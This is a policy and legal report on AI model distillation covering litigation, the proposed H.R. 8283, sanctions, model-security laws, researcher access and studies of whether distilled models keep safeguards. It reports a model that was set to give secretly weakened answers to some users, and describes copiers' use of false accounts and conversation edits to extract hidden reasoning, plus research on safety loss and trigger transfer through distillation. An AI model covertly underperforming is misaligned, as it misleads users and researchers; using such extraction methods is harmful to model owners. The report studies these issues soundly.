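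### The same dispute in Europe and China

European law may be more favorable to a provider's contract terms. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a case about an airline's ban on collecting its flight data, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU's database law limits such contract terms only if that law protects the database. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of an unprotected database by contract, subject to national law. In *Bright Data*, by contrast, Alsup objected to X's terms partly because they restricted material that copyright leaves free.

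EU trade-secret law lets people study and test a publicly available product, though contracts can sometimes limit this. The EU also has a special right for databases that took a substantial investment to build. Investment in creating the data doesn't count, so the right probably doesn't cover answers that a model generates.

In China, the most promising claim is unfair competition. Since October 2025, Chinese law has forbidden businesses to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. That would cover using false accounts to collect a model's answers, if a court accepted that those answers are the provider's data. A Beijing court has also ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company that copied the structure and parameters of a model for turning photographs into cartoons. That case was closer to weight theft than to distillation,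 but the ruling protected a model's parameters, which American copyright law probably doesn't.

### The charge of inconsistency

Henderson and Lemley see an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in developers that trained on other people's work, often without asking, and now object to being copied. They suggest this asymmetry also explains why developers hesitate to sue. A developer that asked a court to enforce its own terms would strengthen the case of every website whose terms it had ignored, and a judge who disliked the contradiction might extend *Bright Data*.

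The developers' best answer is that the copiers used false accounts, whereas reading a public web page doesn't require lying. That is a fair objection to false accounts, but it doesn't justify banning a customer from learning from answers it bought under its own name. The answer is also weaker for a developer that ignored a website's terms or technical barriers, as Reddit accuses Anthropic of doing.

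A second answer is that a distilled model is meant to replace its teacher, while a language model doesn't replace the books it learned from. In 2025 two California judges ruled that training on books was fair use, and Beck Reed Riden notes that they relied partly on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced those books. *ROSS* also supports a distinction between learning from a work and competing with it directly. But a news publisher could make the same complaint about a chatbot that its readers now use instead.

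It is therefore fair to call developers inconsistent when they object to others merely learning from their models' answers. The charge is much weaker when they object to fraud, so a developer that goes to court would do well to focus on the fraud.

### Oxlode sues two rivals

Suppose Oxlode, an American company, discovers two copiers. A rival in Chicago set up a small brokerage, signed Oxlode's contract through it, and trained a student model on 50,000 answers. A developer in Shenzhen bought a genuine broker's key from one of its employees and collected 200,000 answers.

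| Claim | Chicago rival | Shenzhen developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Main claim, against the brokerage that signed | None against the developer; sue the broker if its contract made it responsible for the key |
| Trade secrets | Second claim, based on the sham brokerage | Main claim, based on the bought key |
| CFAA | Leave out, because Oxlode issued the key | Include, because the key belonged to someone else |
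| Copyright | Only for text that Oxlode's adjusters wrote | Only for text that Oxlode's adjusters wrote |
| Section 1201 | Leave out | Leave out |

Oxlode should sue the first rival in Chicago, where federal courts follow *ProCD*, and name both the brokerage and the parent company as defendants. The court can order the rival to hand over its training records, which would settle whether the rival used the answers for training or testing.

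Even a successful lawsuit may bring in less than it costs. Suppose Oxlode lost 40 brokers to the rival, each worth $20,000 a year in profit, for a total loss of $800,000 a year. But the rival's records show that Oxlode's answers raised its model's agreement with human adjusters by only three points. If 30 of the brokers would have switched anyway, the loss from copying falls to $200,000 a year, and a trial could easily cost more than that. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers unless the contract says otherwise.

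Oxlode's main aim should be an early settlement in which the rival retires the student model. The threat of a lawsuit can put strong pressure on a domestic company that depends on local customers and investors. ROSS blamed the cost of its case when it closed in early 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it and more than five years before the appeals court ruled. A weak claim could ruin an honest start-up in the same way. Doximity has accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". Oxlode should therefore be sure of its evidence before it sues.

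Suing the American broker over the sold key could deter other brokers from being careless with their keys. The developer in Shenzhen is much harder to reach, though the Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct abroad if someone carried out part of the scheme in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that rule to uphold damages against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, for worldwide sales. But Hytera marketed its radios in the United States and defended itself in court.

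If the Shenzhen developer has no American business, it can ignore the case. Oxlode would win a judgment by default and probably never collect the money. It could sue in China instead, under the rule against taking data by fraud, but it would have to gather most of the evidence itself, because Chinese courts don't offer American-style access to an opponent's records. If the developer has already published its model's weights, no court can recall the copies. A lawsuit is more likely to deter a foreign developer that wants American customers, cloud contracts or investors, because it could lose all of them if a court ruled against it.

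## What governments can require and punish

A government can act against a foreign copier in ways a private plaintiff can't, such as by cutting it off from American chips and banks. It can also require model owners to protect their models. Almost all the proposals to punish distillation are American, and by early December 2026 none had led to a known penalty. The duties to protect models come mainly from the European Union and California.

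### The White House memorandum of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. In it he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using proxy accounts and prompts that get past safeguards to extract abilities from American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

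Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the promises in Kratsios's memorandum. The administration would tell American developers who was copying their models and how, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practices with them. It would also explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum creates no offence or penalty, so it needs no standard of proof. The promise to share information concerns "unauthorized" distillation, so it does not cover a company that distils its own model or has the owner's permission.

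The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In July a senior official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Three US agencies issued the joint advisory in September.

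The promise to help companies coordinate depends partly on competition law. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that developers were sharing little about distillation because they didn't know what the antitrust rules allowed. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement reassuring companies about sharing information on cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation. Issuing one would cost very little and wouldn't require action by Congress.

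### What H.R. 8283 would count as an attack

H.R. 8283 is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the Michigan Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier must also do at least one of three things:

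- get round an access control, identity check or regional block
- use false or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid training another model on the answers

Training that follows the owner's terms, or has the owner's express permission, isn't an attack. The owner therefore decides which distillation is legitimate.

The table applies this definition to Oxlode, the invented American cargo-claims company, and to some similar cases.

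| Case | Would the bill apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer in Shenzhen uses a key bought from a broker's employee | Yes, because the credentials are unauthorised |
| A Chinese developer uses its own paid account but breaks a ban on training | Yes, because breaking the terms is enough |
| A British university trains a small student on 1,000 answers, in breach of the terms | Yes, because there is no minimum size and no exemption for research |
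| A rival in Chicago sets up a sham brokerage | No, because the penalties cover only foreign companies and people |
| A Chinese developer buys old conversations from someone else | Doubtful, because the definition refers to querying a model |
| A foreign thief copies the file of weights | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| A stranger distils a model on an open server that has no terms of use | Probably not, because a "closed-source" model must have terms |

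The bill is aimed at foreign adversaries, but its wording would also let officials punish the British university for its experiment. Its "entities of concern" include companies based in China or Russia, as well as any foreign person or organisation that attempts a model extraction attack. Officials would be unlikely to punish a university over one experiment.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but says its definition is too broad and relies too heavily on terms of service. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would be a big improvement, because terms of service differ between companies and can change at any time, and some American courts might refuse to enforce a ban on building competing models. Under the current wording,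 the government could sanction a foreign company for breaking a term that a court wouldn't enforce against an American customer.

### From suspicion to sanctions

The bill would let officials infer a copier's purpose without its training records. They could use the volume and pattern of its queries, their concentration on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, and timing that matches the development of another model. Anthropic looks for much the same signs, but honest customers, such as a university testing a model, can show them too.

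As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify attackers and the sellers of fraudulent accounts. The Commerce Department would report to Congress within another 30 days. The State Department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and could keep it online for up to five years.

The bill sets no standard of proof for this list and gives an accused company no hearing. It also bars officials from publishing an owner's confidential information without permission, so the company might see the accusation but not the evidence. According to 何, critics want a public summary of the evidence for every accusation.

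Within 210 days, a committee of officials would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The vote would cover only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so if the assessment takes the full 180 days, the first vote would cover just 30 days of copying. This limit may be a drafting mistake, but it would give companies a last chance to stop.

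Separately, the bill says the President "may" freeze the American property of any attacker that officials have identified, including for earlier attacks, and forbid Americans to deal with that attacker. Just Security argues that this discretion is useful in negotiations, because the President can hold back if the copying stops. The discretion also lets the President drop a well-supported case to protect a trade deal.

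In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031 and require the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and companies.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS. In June, Huizenga tried to add it to a larger bill through an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment kept the same definition of an attack but put the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment and the list.

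H.R. 8283 hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. If it passes this year, it will most likely be as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to that package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It wasn't yet clear whether the package would also include H.R. 8283.

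A separate bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on resisting distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Guidance could help smaller developers that have no security team, and it carries little risk of punishing the wrong company.

### Penalties that need no new law

The Commerce Department can already put a company that copies AI models on the Entity List. Anyone sending that company American technology covered by the export rules then needs a licence, which the department usually refuses. To add a company, the listing committee needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or may do so. This standard is much lower than the one a court would apply. The rules don't mention distillation, so officials would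 have to judge whether a company had permission to distill a model and whether that mattered.

Listing a company may not stop it from distilling. The department has traditionally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export, so a listing wouldn't clearly forbid an American developer to sell model answers to the company. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025 for supporting China's military modernisation, and the three US agencies still accused it of distillation in September 2026.

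By mid-June 2026 an interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the stated reason for listing DeepSeek was its support for China's military and intelligence services. The listing therefore wouldn't have been a penalty for distillation. By mid-October the government still hadn't listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

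IAPS also recommends using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. This law requires the President to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. Permitted distillation wouldn't be theft, and to sanction unauthorised distillation the government would have to argue that a model's answers can reveal a trade secret, a question courts haven't settled.

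Governments can limit access to computing power without proving that anyone distilled a model. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed source also said that American companies' improved defences against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. This is one person's account of one model, but there is no comparable evidence that the threat of sanctions has slowed any company.

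### China's threat to retaliate

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and repeated China's argument that distillation is common practice. China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

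Common practice doesn't excuse false accounts, but it is a stronger argument against the part of H.R. 8283 that would punish a company for breaking the terms of service while using its own account.

The threat is credible. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments suspended these measures that November. H.R. 8283 would apply a similar ownership rule to the affiliates of model copiers, so it could reopen the same dispute. That could harm companies that have no part in a dispute about Claude, such as car makers that need magnets.

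### Who must protect a model

The laws that require model owners to protect their models apply mainly to the largest developers, defined partly by the number of calculations used in training.

| Rule | Who is covered | What it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
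| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Developers of the same models that choose to sign | Detailed protection for weights, including encryption and access checks | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published account of how they secure unreleased weights, which they must then follow | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
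| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU code is the most specific. Signatories must plan for insiders and for non-state outside attackers. They must check who can reach the weights and harden any software that has access to them, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

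SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer that publishes modest precautions and follows them complies, while one that promises more and falls short can be fined. This could discourage ambitious promises, though customers and journalists can compare what companies publish.

There is no equivalent federal duty. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Members of Congress have since introduced an American AI Security Act, but it is not law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has a part on governing frontier AI, is a discussion draft from June.

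The US government has one strong power over model owners, which is export control. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways past their safeguards. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including paying customers as well as copiers. The letter restricted who could have the models but didn't set a standard for keeping them safe.

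### Distillation and open servers under these laws

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to prevent distillation through ordinary accounts. SB 53 covers changing or transferring weights, and distillation does neither. It probably wouldn't cover the contractors who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission either, because the weights stayed where they were. The EU AI Act is broader, and its preamble mentions unauthorised access and model theft, which could include access through false accounts. But the code's detailed measures protect stored weights, so a developer that followed them and ignored distillation would probably not be fined.

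EU law does put a useful duty on the developer of the student model. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open-weight one, must publish a summary of its training data. The Commission's template covers AI-generated data and the models that produced it. A Chinese developer that trained a model on Claude's answers and offered it in the EU would therefore have to disclose this or risk a fine, whether or not Anthropic had given permission. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would still need a way to detect false summaries.

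A small operator with an open server falls outside all these rules. If the published model that Oxlode started with was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, based on the common estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about one-fourteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Fine-tuning on Oxlode's claims would add very little to that total.

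EU data protection law could still apply if strangers could read brokers' personal data on the server. It requires reasonable security and allows fines. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against careless security that harms consumers. But if the server held only Oxlode's model, the company could leave it open without breaking any of these rules. That makes some sense, because Oxlode would bear most of the loss. It makes less sense when strangers use the server to attack other people. Requiring cloud companies to warn customers about open servers would cover that case without making every hobbyist deal with a regulator.

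### Whether governments should punish distillation

The best argument for government action is that private owners have no good options left against foreign copiers. A developer in Shenzhen, for example, can ignore an American court judgment. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation and lose little by it, and that only the government can make them lose enough to deter them. The Center for Data Innovation says existing laws on hacking and trade secrets probably can't stop a large, state-backed campaign.

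Copying a model can also harm the public, beyond the owner's lost sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says distillation lets China get around limits on chip exports. A copied model can also inherit the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If someone used such a model to design a weapon, paying damages to Anthropic wouldn't repair the harm.

The public evidence doesn't yet justify severe penalties. Just Security supports sanctions but acknowledges that nobody has publicly shown how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation. The assessment in H.R. 8283 could help settle this, and would be worth doing even if no sanctions followed. Sanctions could also come too late. Once a developer that copied a model has published its methods or an open-weight model, other companies can build on them even if the first copier is punished.

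The companies that would gain if cheaper rivals disappeared also have too much influence over the proposed system. They supply much of the evidence and write the terms that define an attack. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic may be right, but the government should check the company's evidence independently before acting on it. American cloud companies would have to screen their customers for sanctioned firms, and businesses that use Chinese open-weight models could face legal uncertainty.

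Congress could avoid much of this with a narrower bill. It could limit the offence to large campaigns that use false identities, stolen credentials or methods of getting around a block, and leave ordinary breaches of terms of service to the courts. It could also require independent evidence and let an accused company reply before its name goes on the list. The bill would still cover the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, all of which it says used fraudulent accounts, but not the British university with its 1,000 answers.

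## What safeguards cost open access

Even if Congress spared the British university, a provider could still close its account or limit it to a few hundred queries a day. "Open access" can mean using a hosted model with few restrictions or downloading a model's weights. Safeguards against copying mostly make hosted models harder to use. The debate about published weights is mainly about how people use a model, or a copy of one, that nobody can withdraw.

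### When Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's testing and safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the card revealed that users who asked for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems for training large models, would get deliberately weaker answers without being told.

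The system card gave two reasons. Anthropic didn't want to speed up developers whose safeguards might be worse than its own, and it wanted to enforce its ban on competing models against those most willing to ignore it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by a safety researcher, suggests the safeguards were secret because people who can see when a filter reacts can keep changing a prompt until it gets through. But Anthropic already handled suspected distillation openly, by passing the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user.

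Anthropic expected to weaken answers to about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, more than 30 per cent of their requests would have received weaker answers.

The essay's author and many colleagues hesitated to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their safety research would trigger the measure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared academics could no longer benchmark the model. A researcher who unknowingly tested weakened answers would have published a score that was too low.

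Anthropic apologised the next day and began sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8 too, warning that users might see more false alarms. The newsletter's author had asked Fable "What is protein?" that day and been moved to the weaker model, presumably by the biology filter. A researcher who builds language models for genomes wrote in a comment on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that they wouldn't even try to use Fable. This is one person's account. A visible filter at least lets people know when they need another model.

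### Who loses access to hosted models

Outside auditors rely on access that the companies they examine can revoke. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. According to the paper, companies often block such work through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. In late 2023, for example, the image-generation company Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist, after he published evidence that its model could reproduce film stills. He opened another account to continue, and Midjourney banned that too. A provider trying to prevent model copying could easily ban an auditor for sending too many queries, though preventing copying wasn't Midjourney's aim.

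Studies that researchers never start are hard to count because they leave no record. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that much of the published research comes from groups directly connected to the companies. Thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking the companies' terms. A long list of published audits therefore doesn't show that access is easy.

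Academics who need many queries can look like copiers. OpenAI's February memo to Congress named university research labs as well as Chinese developers among those using its models in ways that would help build competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and removes whole networks at once. A university department may have dozens of accounts on one internet connection and one payment card, so closing networks, which makes sense against a copier with 20,000 accounts, could cut off the whole department because of a mistake about one student.

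Small firms have to keep up with changes to the API. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule against editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's encrypted reasoning. Copiers make such edits to get the model to reveal that reasoning, but honest developers also edit conversations, most often to shorten long ones. These developers can rewrite their software to use Anthropic's own shortening tool, or they can let the API discard the reasoning. Discarding it can make Claude produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

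For several models, including Opus 5.5, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because it sees the most abuse there. But this means a start-up founded in September has to follow a rule that doesn't apply to its older competitor. For the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers all users, which is fairer to competitors but requires more firms to do the work of complying.

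Users have to give up some anonymity to get higher limits, and a person researching abuse by their own government may reasonably refuse to upload a passport. Some safeguards help privacy, though. On several of Anthropic's newer models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning or a linked account can reuse it. This hinders copiers who move conversations between accounts and also protects customers whose transcripts leak.

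People in blocked regions lose the most, but a block can also cut off other users. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the June export controls targeted all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, and led the company to turn off Fable 5 for everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that fear of Chinese access was one cause, and that the dispute raised the question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. If so, researchers have no way to apply for an exemption.

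### Which remedies anyone has tried

| Remedy | Where it has been tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher accounts with free credit | OpenAI's researcher programme; credits that companies donate through a US government pilot | Cuts costs, but doesn't by itself protect a researcher from suspension |
| Higher limits after review | OpenAI and Anthropic raise limits as customers spend more | Helps customers with money more than those with a good research question |
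| Log-probabilities for vetted users | OpenAI approved one team's tests in advance | The study went ahead, but this was a single agreement |
| Independent access body | The EU has one for social media; for AI there are mainly proposals | Regulators can enforce access, but the system is new |

OpenAI's programme has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 in credit. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model used in about 100 academic papers. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through the programme. This saved some studies, but only because the company agreed to it.

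Lambert, who develops open models, wants Anthropic to go further and give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards once it has checked who they are. That would work well for a known university lab, but less well for an independent researcher with no institution or someone who has to stay anonymous.

Vetted access to log-probabilities would help auditors who need exact confidence scores. It would pose little risk to providers, because the last layer that log-probabilities could reveal isn't worth much to someone trying to copy the model.

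In all these schemes, the company chooses who tests its model. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* distinguishes between tests by the company itself, by contractors, and by people with no contract. A researcher who needs the company's approval for each study starts to resemble a contractor. A safe harbour reduces researchers' legal risk but doesn't raise their quotas.

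An independent body could decide whether a study is genuine, leaving the provider to check identities and set security conditions. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask EU regulators to approve access to non-public data from the largest social media platforms and search engines. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. For AI, a September 2026 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearing house that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies may not accept this voluntarily, since several told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

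### The case for publishing weights

When a model's weights are published, nobody needs to steal them or open false accounts to learn from the model. But publishing one model doesn't protect a better one that stays closed. The Chinese companies accused of copying Claude publish many of their own weights, and they allegedly still wanted answers from a better closed model.

Published weights help researchers more than any access scheme could. An auditor can send unlimited queries, see every logit and repeat the study years later on the same model, without the risk of a suspended account. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) argues that better distillation from closed models would also make capable small models cheaper for research labs and teaching. Researchers could then study a closed model's behaviour through a distilled student model whose internals they can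 inspect. They would still have to check their findings on the closed model, because the student may have faults of its own.

Small firms also benefit from open access. Oxlode, the invented cargo-claims company, could not have afforded to train its base model, and it can switch hosting vendors if its current one raises prices.

### The case against copies that nobody can recall

If a model proves dangerous, a provider that hosts it can add a filter or close an account. A developer that has published its model has no such control over the copies, and anyone with a copy can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

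Anthropic says companies have used distillation to approach the abilities of leading models and then released the resulting models without equally strong safeguards. It accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of copying the hacking abilities of American models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also presents distillation as a safety problem.

Some safeguards, such as the filters that redirect Fable's users to Opus 4.8, can't pass to a student because they are separate from the answers a copier collects. The filters do offer some protection, since a student can't learn from a blocked answer. But it can still learn related skills from permitted work, such as finding bugs in the user's own software.

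### Whether students keep their teachers' refusals

Two research teams measured how often models gave unsafe answers before and after distillation. They used different tests, so each row should be read separately.

| Student | Training data | Unsafe answers before (%) | Unsafe answers after (%) | Teacher's unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25,000 harmless medical answers from Meditron-7B | 46 | 86 | 66 |
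| Llama 3 8B Instruct | OpenAI o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 prompts designed to get harmful answers | 12.5 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same replies | 5.0 | 21.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | The same replies | 5.7 | 8.3 | 3.1 |

The first row comes from *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025), in which the student model cost about $12 to make. Jahan and Sun describe the result as a collapse of safety training, but the teacher model already gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the prompts, and its developers had warned against medical use without further work. The main test had only 50 hand-written prompts, and the student gave unsafe answers to ten more of them than the teacher did. The increase from 46 to 86 per cent is better evidence that training on harmless answers can damage a model's existing safeguards.

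The other rows are more surprising, because the students trained on a safer model's replies to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, wanted to make the students safer in ten languages. The change in the Llama model could be due to chance, but repeated training runs confirmed the changes in the other two. All three students also got worse at school maths.

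About a third of the teacher's replies were borderline cases that discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. Removing those examples made two of the students safer than before. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the narrow training made the students forget what they had learned earlier, and they consider this forgetting the biggest cause.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of models more useful but more willing to help with harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 did worse on every safety test than its base model had before distillation. DeepSeek did this distillation itself, so safeguards can weaken even when the owner of the copied model permits it.

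The loss is avoidable. *SafeSteer* (2026) distilled safety from a teacher model that refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student model gained the safety features without refusing the harmless requests. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found mixed effects from distilling reasoning. The rate at which models leaked private information in one test fell from 97 to 50 per cent, but refusals of harmless moral questions rose from 0.5 to 32 per cent.

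Student models can also pick up unsafe behaviour that isn't visible in the training data. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a teacher's willingness to accept harm passed to students through data containing no harmful requests or refusals. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher raised students' unsafe behaviour by 34 percentage points in one setting, though results varied widely between training runs. The students still mostly followed explicit prohibitions, but took destructive actions more often when instructions were unclear.

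Behaviours that a model shows only on certain requests seem harder to pass on to a copy. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused requests containing a secret trigger. Students that learned only from text inherited little of this behaviour, while those that learned from logits could inherit much more. Ordinary refusals also apply only to certain requests, which may be one reason copies trained on harmless answers don't inherit them.

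Anthropic is therefore probably right that copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards unless their developers add new ones. But Jahan and Sun, like Zhang's team, tested small, lightly trained student models, not a commercial model like Kimi K3. Their results support safety testing before a student's weights are released, whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission.

### Whether a ban would protect competition or investment

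Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that eliminating distillation would protect two or three leading companies and disadvantage every other developer. He also considers a ban unenforceable, because any customer can turn saved answers into training data. He would punish large-scale fraud instead, which would leave small developers free to learn from answers whose owners allow it.

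Anthropic's consumer terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing products, including to "train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A small company may not know whether its product competes with a model that has so many uses. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, made a related complaint about Fable, saying Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while weakening it for others who tried. If AI speeds up AI research, this difference in access gives the leading company a growing advantage.

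Supporters of safeguards reply that copying lets rivals skip the expensive part of developing a model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes how developers improve a model through repeated rounds of training, each building on the last. A copier can start from the result, usually paying for the answers it collects but not for the failed experiments that came before.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $100 million a month after running costs and stays competitive for 18 months. Without copying, the model earns $1.8 billion. If a cheap copy appears after six months and cuts earnings to $30 million a month, the total is $960 million and the developer loses money. If the copy appears after nine months, the total is $1.17 billion and the developer still makes a profit.

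In this example, safeguards only have to delay copying by three months, and the developer doesn't need to ban everyone who learns from its answers. The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to limit large covert campaigns but a weak one for restricting a university or a small start-up. Providers could also sell licences to distil, which would bring in money from customers who must now either give up or break the terms, though a provider might refuse to sell one to a close rival.

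### Choosing safeguards by whom they burden

| Safeguard | Whom it burdens | How much | How to ease the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and locked storage | Almost nobody | Very little | Ship software with safe settings |
| No log-probabilities | Auditors and customers who need confidence scores | Little for most, a lot for some studies | Return scores for a fixed set of answers; give vetted users more |
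| Hidden reasoning and limits on editing conversations | People who build or monitor AI agents, especially new firms | Moderate: new code and extra tokens | Give notice and ready-made tools; apply the rule equally to old and new accounts |
| Quotas | Academics with large studies and growing firms | Little for most, but can make a large study impossible | Raise the limit after a review with a deadline |
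| Identity checks | Privacy-minded users, students and sole traders | Moderate | Keep a small quota without documents; accept confirmation from a university |
| Regional blocks | Everyone in the region | Complete loss of official access | License named institutions where the law allows |
| Monitoring and suspension | Honest customers whose prompts look like copying | Nothing for most, severe after a mistake | Register large studies in advance; offer a human appeal |
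| Secretly weakened answers | Wrongly suspected customers and anyone who relies on their results | Severe, because they can't notice it | Tell the user, or refuse openly |
| Ban on training competing models | Small developers and researchers | Moderate to severe | Define competition narrowly; exempt small studies; sell licences |

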